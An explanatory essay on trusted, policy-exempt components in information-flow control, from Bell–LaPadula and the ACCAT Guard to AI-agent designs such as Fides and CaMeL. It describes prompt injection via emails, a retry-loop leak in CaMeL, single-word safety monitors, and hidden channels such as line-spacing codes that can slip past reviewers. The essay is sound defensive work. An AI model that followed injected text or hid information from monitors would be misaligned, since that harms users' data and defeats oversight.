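# The trusted component that is exempt from policy in AI oversight systems

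## Why a rule on information flow needs an exception

Information-flow control, in computer security, governs where data may go after somebody has read it. Ordinary access control, such as a list of people who may open a file, doesn't restrict what a reader does with the data. A program with permission to open a salary file can copy the salaries into an email, which the file's list doesn't cover. Flow control addresses this by attaching a mark to the data and carrying it through every copy, calculation and summary. Researchers developed the idea in the 1970s, largely for military computers that held documents of several classification levels. Engineers now apply it to AI systems that read a person's mail and act on it.

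Practical systems of this kind contain an exempt component, which is a program, model or person whose decisions the flow policy accepts even when they break its general rule. It might be a program that releases a secret after encrypting it, a model that judges a document harmless, or a person who clicks "approve". Designers include it because the rule without exceptions would forbid things that a useful system has to do.

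### Labels, the lattice and the join

The mark on the data is called a label. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* describes labels mathematically, using a set of security classes, a relation that fixes which class may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of combined data. In the simplest case, the classes form a line from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret, and information may only move up. In other cases, the order branches. For example, in a database of medical, financial and criminal records, medical data may flow into a file marked "medical and financial", but neither "medical" nor "financial" ranks above the other.

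Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above them both, called their join. Data derived from two sources takes the join of the sources' classes. This keeps the policy consistent. If a policy forbade copying a secret number *a* into a public file but allowed writing *a + b* there, anyone could set *b* to zero and get the secret.

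Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article by the company's engineers, works through an inbox. Alex asks an AI assistant to deal with some unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and only Alex and Priya may read it. The other is from Marco, who is curious about the sales and has no right to see them yet; Alex and Marco may read that one. The assistant reads both and writes a summary. Its label is

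{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

With lists of readers, "stricter" means "fewer readers", so the join is the intersection. The join is the loosest label that respects both sources. An empty list would also respect them, but it would lock Alex out for no reason. Without an exception, the summary may go only to Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the first list would have held all three names, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could have replied to Marco without an exception.

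The label is {Alex} whether the summary quotes the sales figures or reads "see you on Thursday", because the calculation ignores wording. This makes the rule strong, since clever phrasing cannot loosen a label, but it also means that a harmless summary is restricted as tightly as one that reveals the figures.

For integrity, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) instead uses lists of possible writers and joins them by union. If A, B and C could edit one document and B, C and D could edit another, any of the four could have influenced a text based on both. In the two-level version, where data is either trusted or untrusted, a single untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. The restrictive label that data picks up from a secret or untrusted source is called its taint.

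### Noninterference, and a PIN checker that cannot have it

A strict flow rule is meant to enforce noninterference, which means that restricted inputs have no effect on what an observer at a lower level sees. SRI, the research institute where the theory began, says that one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other sees later. A program can be tested for noninterference by running it from two starting states with the same public values but different secrets, then comparing the public results. The program fails if the results differ for any such pair.

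The test needs two runs because a secret can leak through an instruction that did not run. Denning's example is the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", where *b* starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who reads *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. A guard that checks only the instructions a program executes will miss this leak.

Even ordinary programs can violate noninterference. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) gives encryption as an example. The encrypted text depends on the secret text, so noninterference would forbid sending it over a public line, where encryption is needed. A password check also violates the rule. *Relaxing Noninterference*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes by Fredrikson, reduces the check to a few instructions for a numeric PIN: set *auth* to 0; if the guess equals the PIN,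 set *auth* to 1. If the guess is 4071, *auth* becomes 1 on a machine whose PIN is 4071 but stays 0 on one whose PIN is 9938, so the public results differ even though the public inputs are the same. Marking *auth* as secret would restore noninterference, but the machine could then never tell customers whether their PIN had been accepted.

How much does the answer give away? Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2002), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Leakage of Confidential Data*, measure such leaks in bits, the unit in which one fair coin toss counts as 1. If a guess is right with probability *q*, the yes-or-no answer reveals on average

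B(q) = q · log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) · log₂(1/(1 − q))

For a random four-digit PIN, *q* is 1/10,000, and the sum comes to

0.0001 × 13.288 + 0.9999 × 0.000144 ≈ 0.00133 + 0.00014 ≈ 0.0015 bits

The whole PIN holds log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The average information gained from a guess combines two very different outcomes. The guesser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of learning the whole PIN, and otherwise rules out only one of the 10,000 possibilities.

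One guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, too little to justify redesigning a cash machine, but the guesser can try again. Fredrikson writes the attack as a loop that starts at 0 and adds 1 until the answer is yes. On average this finds the PIN after about 5,000 tries, and after 9,999 refusals only one candidate is left. If the machine blocks the card after three failures, the guesser's chance of success is 3 in 10,000, but that protection comes from the counter, which is separate from the comparison. The comparison itself gives some protection to long secrets, though a four-digit PIN is far too short to benefit. Fredrikson recounts a theorem by Dennis Volpano and Geoffrey Smith under which a program that reliably copies secrets of every length using only equality tests needs a number of tests that grows faster than any polynomial in the length.

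The form of the question matters as much as the number of questions. A checker that answers "is the PIN lower than my guess?" also returns one yes or no, but it lets the guesser halve the list of possible PINs each time. Fourteen answers are then enough to find any PIN, because fourteen halvings can separate 16,384 possibilities.

The same thing happens in current AI systems. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined CaMeL, a well-known design for protecting AI agents, and found that its flow tracking ran inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each attempt could leak one bit. Most flow-control methods tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but with unlimited retries an attacker's program could extract the entire secret bit by bit.

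Geoffrey Smith argues that an average measure, such as a count of bits, can fail as a guarantee when the threat is one lucky guess. If half of all customers chose 1234 and the rest chose at random, the PIN would still hold about 7.6 bits by the standard measure, but a first guess of 1234 would open half the accounts. The figure of 0.0015 bits holds for random PINs, but people do not choose PINs at random.

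### Labels that only tighten

The PIN checker needs an exception on its first day of use. Other systems follow the rule at first but later become too restrictive to use. A join can tighten a label but never loosen it, so each new source that a long-running program reads may tighten its labels further. In Denning's lattice, information can flow from any class to the highest one but cannot flow back down. Sabelfeld and Myers call this tightening label creep and say it made systems that attach labels at run time too restrictive for general use, because their results end up with labels too sensitive for the results' intended use. In the inbox example, a third email that Alex and Chen may read would change nothing, since the label already allows only Alex. But a shared assistant that also serves Priya would soon hold notes that nobody may read.

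*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test one way better engineering might avoid this problem. The researchers modelled teams of AI agents that divide up a task, typically of 20 steps, some of which bring in sensitive data. An agent that touches sensitive data permanently takes on a high label and passes it on with anything it tells other agents. The researchers varied which agents could communicate with each other and counted the steps that took place under a high label.

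Layout affected how far the high label spread. When every message had to pass through a central coordinator, and four of the 20 steps were sensitive, about 5 percentage points more of the steps carried the high label than under an ideal layout in which agents spoke only to those who needed their results. Denser networks lost fewer steps to the high label, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss. Spreading the work over more agents also helped, but it created more links to watch. If all agents can talk to one another, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Confining the sensitive steps to a few agents also reduced the spread. But even the ideal layout lost some steps, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss. The simulation involved no actual language model, and it counted steps under a high label, which are at risk of being blocked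 but may not be. The conclusion does not depend much on either limitation, because it follows from the rule that labels can rise but not fall.

More precise tracking helps in the same limited way. If an analysis can establish that Priya's email had no influence on the reply to Marco, the reply does not need the strict label. But when the influence is real, as in the PIN checker, the rule forbids the answer even if the tracking is perfect.

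### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification deliberately loosens a confidentiality label so that more people may read the data. Endorsement deliberately raises an integrity label so that untrusted data may influence a protected action. Alex declassifies the summary by deciding that Marco may have it after all. An assistant needs an endorsement to follow the installation steps on a public web page, because a stranger wrote the page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats both as controlled exceptions, without which conservative restrictions can stop agents from finishing legitimate work.

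The two are mathematical mirror images and are easy to confuse in practice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a case that involves both. A workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release, and the source may answer only yes or no. The answer carries very little information, but a "yes" sends the whole confidential draft outside the organization. Limiting the size of an answer therefore does not limit its consequences, and Zhou and Zhang conclude that the system must also check whether the source has the authority to approve a release.

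An exception need not void the rest of the guarantee. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which endorsement is an explicit instruction that an auditor can find in the code. They gave a machine-checked proof that the confidentiality guarantee still holds when integrity is relaxed. The proof cannot establish whether a particular endorsement was wise, so the exempt component, whether a person or a program, has to make that judgement.

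### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure would break the policy. The term misleads newcomers because it doesn't imply that the component is trustworthy, which would require good evidence that it will not fail. As early as 1976, Denning complained that existing systems relied mainly on assumptions of "trustworthiness" to keep information from leaking between cooperating programs.

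The trusted computing base consists of all the parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. It tends to be larger than people expect. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that if a compiler checks a program's flows, the trusted computing base includes both the part of the compiler that does the checking and the part that generates code. In the cash machine example, it also includes the counter that blocks the card after three failed attempts.

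An exempt component is always in the trusted computing base, but it is harder to test than the part that computes joins. That part has a narrow job with a right answer, so a programmer can check it against the definition. The exempt component decides whether a release is acceptable, which is often a matter of judgement. Its mistakes are also hard to catch afterwards, because once it has put a looser label on the data, every later check uses that label and correctly lets the data pass.

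### Agents, prompt injection and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a shell. The model requests a call, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Instructions and retrieved data therefore arrive in one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants text in data that the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outsider. Full noninterference would stop this, but by their account it would also come close to barring an agent that has read anything confidential from any later tool call with publicly visible effects. Designers therefore settle for weaker guarantees with exceptions. In Microsoft's Fides, for example,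 an agent may act on one bit of untrusted data. Many designs also include a monitor, a model that inspects another model's actions or outputs and can flag or block them. One such monitor, in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), answers with a single word, SAFE or BLOCKED. A monitor that can only block adds a restriction and needs no exemption, but one whose "safe" releases data that the labels would have held back is an exempt component. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, takes the first approach, letting a model's verdict veto an action or send it up for review but never authorise one.

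### Four questions for any exempt component

*Agent libOS* recounts that earlier research on declassification sorts release policies by what a system releases, who may release it, where, and when. That scheme suits a program with a release rule written in advance. When a model or a tired reviewer decides instead, the pressure on them and the chance that anyone would notice a mistake matter more. Four questions cover these concerns, and the PIN checker is an example with good answers to them.

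What is exempt? At the cash machine it is one comparison and its yes-or-no result. The rest of the program stays under the rule.

Anyone at the keypad can enter a guess, so an attacker can influence the check by choosing one of the two values it compares. Stricter designs require robust declassification, the rule that untrusted data may not influence what is declassified or whether declassification happens.

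Each answer reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, and the total leaked depends on how many answers the guesser can get. A figure for a single decision is therefore of little use unless the number of decisions is limited.

Unlike a language model, the checker has so few instructions that a reviewer can read them in a minute and work out everything they could reveal.

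## Trusted subjects and human guards in military computers

Military computers of the 1970s needed exempt components much larger than a PIN checker. People with different clearances shared one machine, and the US Air Force worried about how well commercial operating systems kept those users' files apart. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research corporation MITRE, proposed a mathematical model of what such a machine should allow. The model became the baseline for military systems, and it formally allows some programs to break its rules.

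### No reading up, no writing down

The model divides a computer into subjects, which are users and programs, and objects, such as files. Every object has a classification, and every subject has a clearance and a current level. The current level may be lower than the clearance, for example when someone cleared for top secret logs in to do confidential work. *Formal Models for Computer Security*, a 1981 survey by Landwehr of the Naval Research Laboratory, sums up the model as two rules. No user may read information classified above their clearance ("no read up"), and no user may lower the classification of information ("no write down"). Bell and LaPadula called the second rule the star-property.

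The first rule, on reading, is familiar from paper files, but the second, on writing, exists because of programs. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes the attack that Bell and LaPadula feared. A user without clearance writes a program that looks useful and leaves it where an administrator cleared for secret files will run it. The program runs with the administrator's right to read those files and copies them to a place where the user can read them. The first rule allows every read in this attack, so only a rule on writing can stop the leak.

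The exact statement compares the subject's current level with the object's classification, for each kind of access that the subject holds:

```
read:     subject's level ≥ object's classification
append:   subject's level ≤ object's classification
write:    subject's level = object's classification
```

Appending means adding to a file without seeing its contents, while "write" here includes reading. An officer working at the secret level may therefore read a confidential map, edit a secret report and add a line to a top secret log, but may not correct the confidential map.

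Bell and LaPadula then limited this rule to some subjects. As McLean restates it in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), the star-property has to hold only for subjects in a chosen subset *S′* of the set of all subjects *S*. The subjects outside *S′* are called trusted. A trusted subject must still obey "no read up", and it still needs an entry in the machine's table of permissions for each file it uses, but it may read at one level and write at a lower one.

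Landwehr explains the exemption by noting that the star-property is stricter than military practice, which lets a general who has read secret documents write an unclassified letter. A trusted subject is one that people can rely on not to compromise security even while it breaks the rule. The mathematics does not represent this hope about the subject's behaviour; it only lists the subjects in *S′*, to which the star-property applies. If a designer left *S′* empty, every program on the machine would be exempt, and the star-property would still formally hold because it would apply to no subject.

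### Which programs needed the exemption

The standard example is a print spooler, the program that holds documents in a queue until the printer is free, which Rushby (1981) analyzes in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. The spooler runs at the highest level so that it can read everybody's documents. If the queued files also carry the highest classification, users with lower clearances cannot check on their own print jobs. Designers therefore label each queued file at its owner's level. The spooler can then read and print a confidential file but cannot delete it afterwards, because the policy forbids it to change anything below its own level. The ban is justified because a program that had read secrets could signal them by choosing which lower-level files to delete. But it also means that used files pile up until somebody exempts the spooler.

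KSOS, a Defense Department project to build a secure operating system compatible with UNIX, had a longer list of trusted processes. It included the spoolers, the programs that back up and restore files, and parts of the interface to a communications network. A restore program has to be trusted because it reads a tape that holds files of every security level and must put the confidential ones back as confidential.

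Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, a guide for developers, surveyed the secure systems of the previous 10 to 15 years and concluded that virtually all applications needed functions that violate the Bell–LaPadula model. These functions did ordinary jobs. Because of them, a team can prove that its specification obeys the model, yet the proof may not apply to the system it will deliver.

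The same need arose in protecting integrity. Ken Biba inverted the model in 1975 so that unreliable data could not contaminate reliable data. Under this rule, a railway's passenger displays may take data from the signalling system but may affect it only through a trusted interface, such as a member of the control staff. *Multilevel Security* criticizes both models for needing trusted subjects without offering an effective way to protect or confine them.

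One early answer was to ask the user. SIGMA, a message system that the Navy tested in the Military Message Experiment, had a "trusted job" for operations that broke the security model, and it made users confirm any activity that could leak information to a lower classification level. Landwehr reports that most users confirmed every operation without understanding or thinking about it, so the confirmations linked each exception to a person but added very little judgement. Approval prompts in today's AI agents have to contend with the same habit.

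### A theorem that an insecure system also satisfies

Many people took comfort from the Basic Security Theorem, which Bell and LaPadula had proved. It concerns a machine that changes state as it grants and withdraws access. If the first state is secure, and no step adds a forbidden access or keeps one that has become forbidden, then every later state is secure too.

McLean showed how little this establishes. Marvin Schaefer, another security researcher, had suggested replacing the star-property with roughly its reverse, under which a subject may write to any object classified at or below its own level. A program that has read secrets may then copy them into unclassified files, and McLean's example of such a file was the *Washington Post*. The corresponding "security theorem" can be proved for this model in almost the same way. The proof uses induction, the argument that a property which holds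 at the start and survives each step always holds, and this works for nearly any definition of a secure state, including a bad one. McLean added that Bell and LaPadula seem to have wanted only to show that security could be treated this way, and that others had read more into it.

The gap is even wider for trusted subjects because the theorem's condition on writing covers only members of *S′*. Two spoolers could both be outside *S′*, one that deletes files after printing them and another that copies every secret document into an unclassified directory where it has permission to write. A machine running either one counts as secure under the theorem. All evidence that the machine is running the first spooler rather than the second must come from outside the theorem, and Landwehr found that the model gave little guidance on which processes deserve trust.

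Changing labels can also expose secrets. McLean described "System Z", a Bell–LaPadula machine on which any user can ask the administrator to temporarily declassify any file. Low users can then read everything, and no read or write ever breaks a rule. Bell replied that this was cheating, because changing a label was not a legal operation in the model. McLean answered that the model had never explicitly ruled it out. A further rule, called tranquility, fixes the problem. In its strong form, labels never change while the system runs, and in its weak form, they never change in a way that violates the security policy. Under the strong form, nobody can lower the label on a secret file, so a trusted subject has to release its contents by copying them into a new file with a lower label.

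### The ACCAT Guard

Some systems existed mainly to make such releases. The best documented is the ACCAT Guard, built by the contractor Logicon for the US Navy in the late 1970s and named after a Navy command-and-control testbed. It linked two databases of different classification so that people on the lower system could get answers from the higher one.

Walker's *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980) describes the path of a request. Suppose an analyst on a secret system asks a top secret system which ships are in a certain area. The Guard passes the query up. The reply lists the ships and the intelligence source that reported each one. An operator or a program on the Guard sanitizes the reply by removing the sources. The security kernel, the small core of the operating system that checks every access, then presents the sanitized text to a person called the Security Watch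 Officer, who decides its classification. If the officer judges it secret or lower, the Guard forwards it. Otherwise it goes back for more sanitizing.

Accounts differ on messages going from low to high. Rushby says they pass without hindrance, while Landwehr says operators also monitor these requests. In both accounts, the exemption applies to messages going from high to low, and the officer and a trusted process share it. The officer makes the decision, and the process carries it out by moving the text to the lower level, which the kernel's general rule forbids.

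Walker states one duty for the software, which is to let nothing pass down until the kernel has shown it to the officer. For the review to be meaningful, the software must also ensure that the text that leaves is exactly what the officer read, with nothing attached, and that the approval comes from the officer's keyboard and not from another program.

Even perfect software of this kind would leave the officer with a hard task, because text can carry hidden information. Landwehr's survey mentions that a program can hide information in its ordinary printed output by varying the line spacing. A reply of 40 lines has 39 gaps. If each gap can be single or double, the spacing can hold 39 bits, enough for a seven-letter word at five bits a letter. An officer who checked every word would notice only uneven spacing. A program that reset all the spacing before display would close this channel, but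 a hostile program on the high side could still hide information in its choice of synonyms or the order in which it listed the ships.

The officer's workload was a separate problem. In the FORSCOM Guard, an Army version, a single operator screened the traffic for several terminals. The guard stood between those terminals and one host computer, so its programs could use information about what users were likely to be doing to filter more accurately. Two more guards, planned for the space shuttle programme and for an air intelligence system in Korea, were to have no operator. Their software would check, for instance, whether the last command was an editing command, which has a stereotyped response, or a database query, which might return something important. A later system for troop-movement plans, the Command and Control Guard, examined the content of each record before deciding whether to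 release it. Designers could automate these cases because the traffic was regular. Landwehr expected programs to sanitize highly formatted text within a few years but doubted that anyone could write one for text in general.

### What the critics objected to

Walker called the Guard a relatively simple application. A year later Rushby quoted a report by Landwehr that verifying its trusted processes had taken far more resources than planned, and argued that the design made this inevitable. The Guard has to move information in both directions, with different requirements for each, but its builders chose the KSOS kernel, which permits movement only from low to high. Trusted processes built to bypass the kernel therefore had to do half of the Guard's job. Rushby could not see what the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security.

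The objection applies to trusted subjects generally. Once a system has them, its security depends on both the kernel and the trusted processes, and Rushby found no theory of how their properties combine: "we do not know what it is that we have to prove". *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, by MITRE's Nibaldi (1979), had already included in the trusted computing base both the kernel's protection and the kind of services trusted processes provide. That definition stopped people from counting the kernel alone, but it did not specify what a spooler should be proved to do.

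Rushby proposed starting from what each component has to do, and treating each one as if it sat in its own locked box, connected to the others by a few known wires. A print server in such a box has its own requirements, such as printing the correct classification on each cover page and never mixing one print job into another, so it needs no exemption from a general rule. A programmer can test or prove that the server meets those requirements.

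Another of Rushby's examples contains a true exempt component. A device sits between a computer and a public network and encrypts what the computer sends. The network needs readable addresses to deliver the packets, so some information has to bypass the encryption. The software on the secret side is too large to verify and might slip secret text into the bypass, so the designer puts a small program there, called a censor, to check that what passes looks like legitimate addressing traffic. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could cut the illicit flow to an acceptable rate. Some leakage remains, but it passes through the censor, the only part of the design permitted to send readable text out.

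Because separate boxes cost money, Rushby also described a "separation kernel" that imitates them on one machine. An existing example, built at a British defence laboratory, took up about 5,000 words of memory. To prove that components have no hidden connections, the verifier gives each component its own copy of any storage location they share, which cuts the connection through that location. If the components are then completely isolated, the cut connections were the only ones. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984), Rushby developed the idea into a three-layer structure and still complained that conventional kernels tended to be large and complex.

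This is a real improvement for the spooler and the censor, whose duties can be specified, but it helps the Guard less. A separation kernel can ensure that every downward message passes through the Watch Officer, but deciding whether a list of ships is still top secret without its sources takes judgement.

In *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (1984), Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean argued that when a system enforces Bell–LaPadula plus a set of exemptions, neither its users nor its designers can easily tell what rules it follows. They wrote a model from the user's point of view, in the vocabulary of the application. Only a user in the role of "downgrader" may lower a classification, and only a "releaser" may send out a draft message. The model thus states the rule for release and makes a person responsible for it, whereas Bell–LaPadula exempted a subject by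 leaving it out of *S′* without explanation. The model assumes that people in those roles use them properly, and nobody built a trustworthy implementation that would have tested it in use.

### Clark and Wilson: certify the procedure

Businesses had long controlled exceptions in another way. David D. Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David R. Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described it in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Companies worry more about who changes their ledgers than about who reads them. They protect the ledgers by following bookkeeping procedures and dividing each transaction among several employees.

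In Clark and Wilson's model, protected data such as account balances can change only through approved programs called transformation procedures. People certify each procedure once they are satisfied that it keeps valid data valid. A transfer, for example, might have to leave the combined total of the two accounts unchanged. The computer then enforces a list of which users may use which procedures to change which data. A separate program checks that the data is valid to begin with.

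The exemption in Clark and Wilson's model is narrower than in Bell and LaPadula's. In Bell and LaPadula's model, a spooler outside *S′* is exempt from the star-property for every file it can reach. In Clark and Wilson's, a payroll clerk may have permission to run the payroll procedure on the payroll accounts, but that permission does not extend to any other program or account.

Several of Clark and Wilson's rules concern people. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. The list of combinations must keep duties apart, so that the employee who authorizes a purchase is not the one who records that the goods arrived. Each procedure must log enough for someone to reconstruct what happened, and no procedure can erase the log. A procedure that accepts untrusted input, such as figures typed at a keyboard, must either turn it into valid data or reject it. In the terms used for AI agents,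 this is an endorsement, and Clark and Wilson require it to be safe for every possible input, including those an attacker would choose.

The computer can enforce the list exactly, but it cannot check whether the certifiers did their work well. Two employees who collude can also defeat the separation of duties. The model's strengths are that it identifies who is responsible for each procedure and that one dishonest or careless person is not enough to defeat the controls.

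### What, who, where and when

By the 2000s researchers were building information-flow control into programming languages, and a programmer could write an exception as a single instruction, such as *declassify(x)*. It was hard to say what guarantee remained once a program contained such an exception. In *Dimensions and Principles of Declassification* (2005), Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands introduced a way to classify release policies by what information is released, who releases it, and where and when the release happens.

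A rule on *what* is harder to write than it looks. Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (2004), use the example of a program that may publish the average of some secret salaries. Take three employees who earn 40,000, 50,000 and 90,000. The average is 60,000, and the program may announce it. But suppose the program first overwrites the second and third salaries with the first:

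```
b := a
c := a
public := declassify((a + b + c) / 3)
```

The program now publishes 40,000, the first employee's exact salary, although the declassified expression is still an average. The rule catches this by requiring that any two sets of starting salaries with the same average produce the same public results. If the first employee instead earns 90,000 and the third 40,000, the starting average is still 60,000, but the program publishes 90,000 instead of 40,000, so it fails. The rule specifies precisely what may be released, but it does not address whether anyone should publish the average of three salaries, from which an employee who knows one colleague's pay can work out the other's.

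Rules on *who* may release data make each release depend on someone's authority. Some let only the data's owner loosen its label, which protects the owner from other people but not from the owner's own mistakes.

*Where* can refer to security levels or to places in the code. A policy on levels might let secret data become public only through the censor, and a policy on code might allow leaks only at instructions marked *declassify*. An auditor knows where to look under either policy, but neither limits how much information passes through the permitted place.

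A rule on *when* a secret may be released can require some event to happen first. For example, a seller may release a software key only after the buyer has paid, which requires an accurate record of the payment. A rule can also depend on how much effort it takes to extract the secret, as in Volpano and Smith's theorem on guessing long secrets with equality tests. This kind of rule works only if the secret is long and hard to guess.

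The ACCAT Guard looks rather lopsided on this scheme. Its design clearly specified *who* (the Watch Officer), *where* (the downgrading process) and *when* (display before release), but left *what* only to the officer's opinion.

Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed tests that any definition of secure declassification should pass. One requires a program without declassification to satisfy full noninterference. Another requires that a legitimate release not mask a different leak. The coded line spacing is such a leak. The officer's approval covers the list of ships, but a definition that treated everything in the approved message as released would also count the hidden word as released.

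### Robust declassification

An attacker can influence what is released even when all of these rules hold. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers addressed this danger in *Robust Declassification* (2001), which compares a passive attacker, who only watches the system's public behaviour, with an active one, who can also change part of the system. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more than the passive one. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic later applied the idea to programs in *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (2004).

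Take Alex's confidential sales figure, and a program that publishes it on request:

```
flag := read(public web form)
if flag = 1 then
    public := declassify(sales)
```

Anyone can fill in the form. To test the program, run it with sales of 40 and again with sales of 70. If Marco enters 0, nothing is published in either run, and Marco cannot tell the two apart. If Marco enters 1, the public results are 40 and 70. Marco's choice of input has decided whether the secret comes out, so the program is not robust. The repair changes one line:

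```
flag := read(Alex's own keyboard)
if flag = 1 then
    public := declassify(sales)
```

What Marco enters in the form now has no effect. The figure becomes public if Alex enters 1 and stays secret if Alex enters 0.

The 2004 paper requires that untrusted data influence neither the decision to declassify nor the value released. If only the decision were protected, an untrusted user could still choose what is released. Suppose that Alex approves the release of the variable *sales*, but the program first fills *sales* from whichever file the web form names. Marco could then name the payroll file, and Alex's approval would release the payroll data. A compiler can check both requirements from the integrity labels, without running the program.

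By this standard the ACCAT Guard was not robust. Analysts on the lower system chose the queries, which determined the top secret records that reached the Watch Officer's screen. An analyst could ask a series of questions whose answers were harmless individually but together revealed something no officer would have released all at once. The Guard was meant to answer such questions, so this is hardly a flaw in its construction, but applying the standard shows a route of influence that Walker's single duty for the software does not cover.

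The PIN checker also fails, because whoever types the guess influences what the answer reveals, and no useful PIN checker could avoid this. In a longer 2006 version of their work, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic let the programmer endorse the guess, which marks it as fit to influence the release. They called the weaker guarantee that remains "qualified robustness".

That endorsement is reasonable for the PIN checker if a counter limits the number of attempts. The rule doesn't require the counter, though, or prevent a careless endorsement. If a programmer endorses the public web form, the program passes the compiler's check and publishes the sales figure whenever Marco enters 1.

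## Fides: an agent that may act on one bit of untrusted data

A PIN checker needs an endorsement because its answer depends on a guess that anyone can type. An AI agent that reads mail has the same problem on a larger scale, since strangers write some of the text it has to act on. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented an agent called Fides in 2025. Its policy can allow a similarly narrow exception, in which untrusted text may influence an action through an answer of limited size, such as a yes or a no.

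### A check in code before every tool call

Fides labels every message and tool result in the agent's conversation for both integrity and confidentiality. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Tools label their results and can label each field separately, so an email's body can be untrusted while its date is trusted.

A conversation's label is the join of its messages' labels. Fides cannot precisely trace which parts of a prompt shaped the model's answer, so it gives the answer the label of the entire prompt.

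Before each tool call, ordinary program code compares the labels with the policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic conditions: only trusted sources influenced the call, and everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. A tool's policy can require both conditions or allow the call if either holds. Allowing either gives a form of robust declassification, in which data may go to someone outside its list of readers only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

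These checks alone would make an agent nearly useless. A single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted, and Fides would then refuse every later call that needs a trusted decision. When a result would tighten the conversation's label, Fides therefore stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and Fides fills in the contents when the call runs.

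This way of hiding data comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text. In strict versions, as *Twin Agent* (2026) describes them, the planning model never sees the quarantined model's answer, and ordinary code inserts it into the tool call. Fides, by contrast, hides only data that would tighten the label, and its planner can use an "inspect" tool to copy a variable's contents and label into the conversation. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL does not offer this choice because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

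### One task, label by label

Suppose Alex asks Fides to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Dana, Alex's manager. The emails come from Priya, Marco and Chen, and only Alex and the sender may read each one. The join of the three reader lists is {Alex}.

| Step | Label of the conversation | Label of the hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | trusted, public | none yet |
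| The planner calls the mail tool, and the software stores the emails as E | trusted, public | E: untrusted, {Alex} |
| The planner has the quarantined model summarise E, and the software stores the answer as S | trusted, public | S: untrusted, {Alex} |
| The planner asks to send S to Dana | trusted, public | S: untrusted, {Alex} |

Dana is not on the list {Alex}, so the last step fails the condition on readers. It meets the other condition, because the planner chose the tool and the recipient without seeing any untrusted text. A policy that requires only one of the two conditions allows the call, and Alex's request in effect declassifies the summary to Dana. If the planner had read the emails itself, the conversation's label would have been "untrusted, {Alex}" by the last step, and the call would have failed both conditions.

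The summary has no such protection. Costa and colleagues note that an instruction in one of the emails could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. It could also make the model include a passage from Priya's email that Alex would have left out. A stricter policy can require the message to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send a summary of a stranger's email. The policies that Costa and colleagues tested check only the decision to call the tool, not the integrity of what it sends. This makes them weaker than the 2004 rule of robust declassification, which also bars untrusted data from influencing the released value.

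### What one bit can do

The summary task needs the same calls whatever the emails contain, but for other tasks the planner has to learn something from the data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

The planner sends the quarantined model the emails, the question and a required output format, here true or false. Constrained decoding enforces the format by letting the model choose, at each step, only words that keep the answer valid. The model can therefore return only "true" or "false", whatever instructions an email contains. The planner inspects the answer. If it is "true", a further query extracts the date, time and participants into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

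The conversation now contains a value that came from untrusted text, so the general rule would block the calendar call. Fides makes the exception possible by adding the output's type to its label and ordering types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes/no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text, and accepting the answer is an endorsement. The exempt component is the policy rule that accepts short answers, together with the quarantined model that supplies them. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from a list of *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. If the three options are to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email, the answer carries at most about 1.58 bits.

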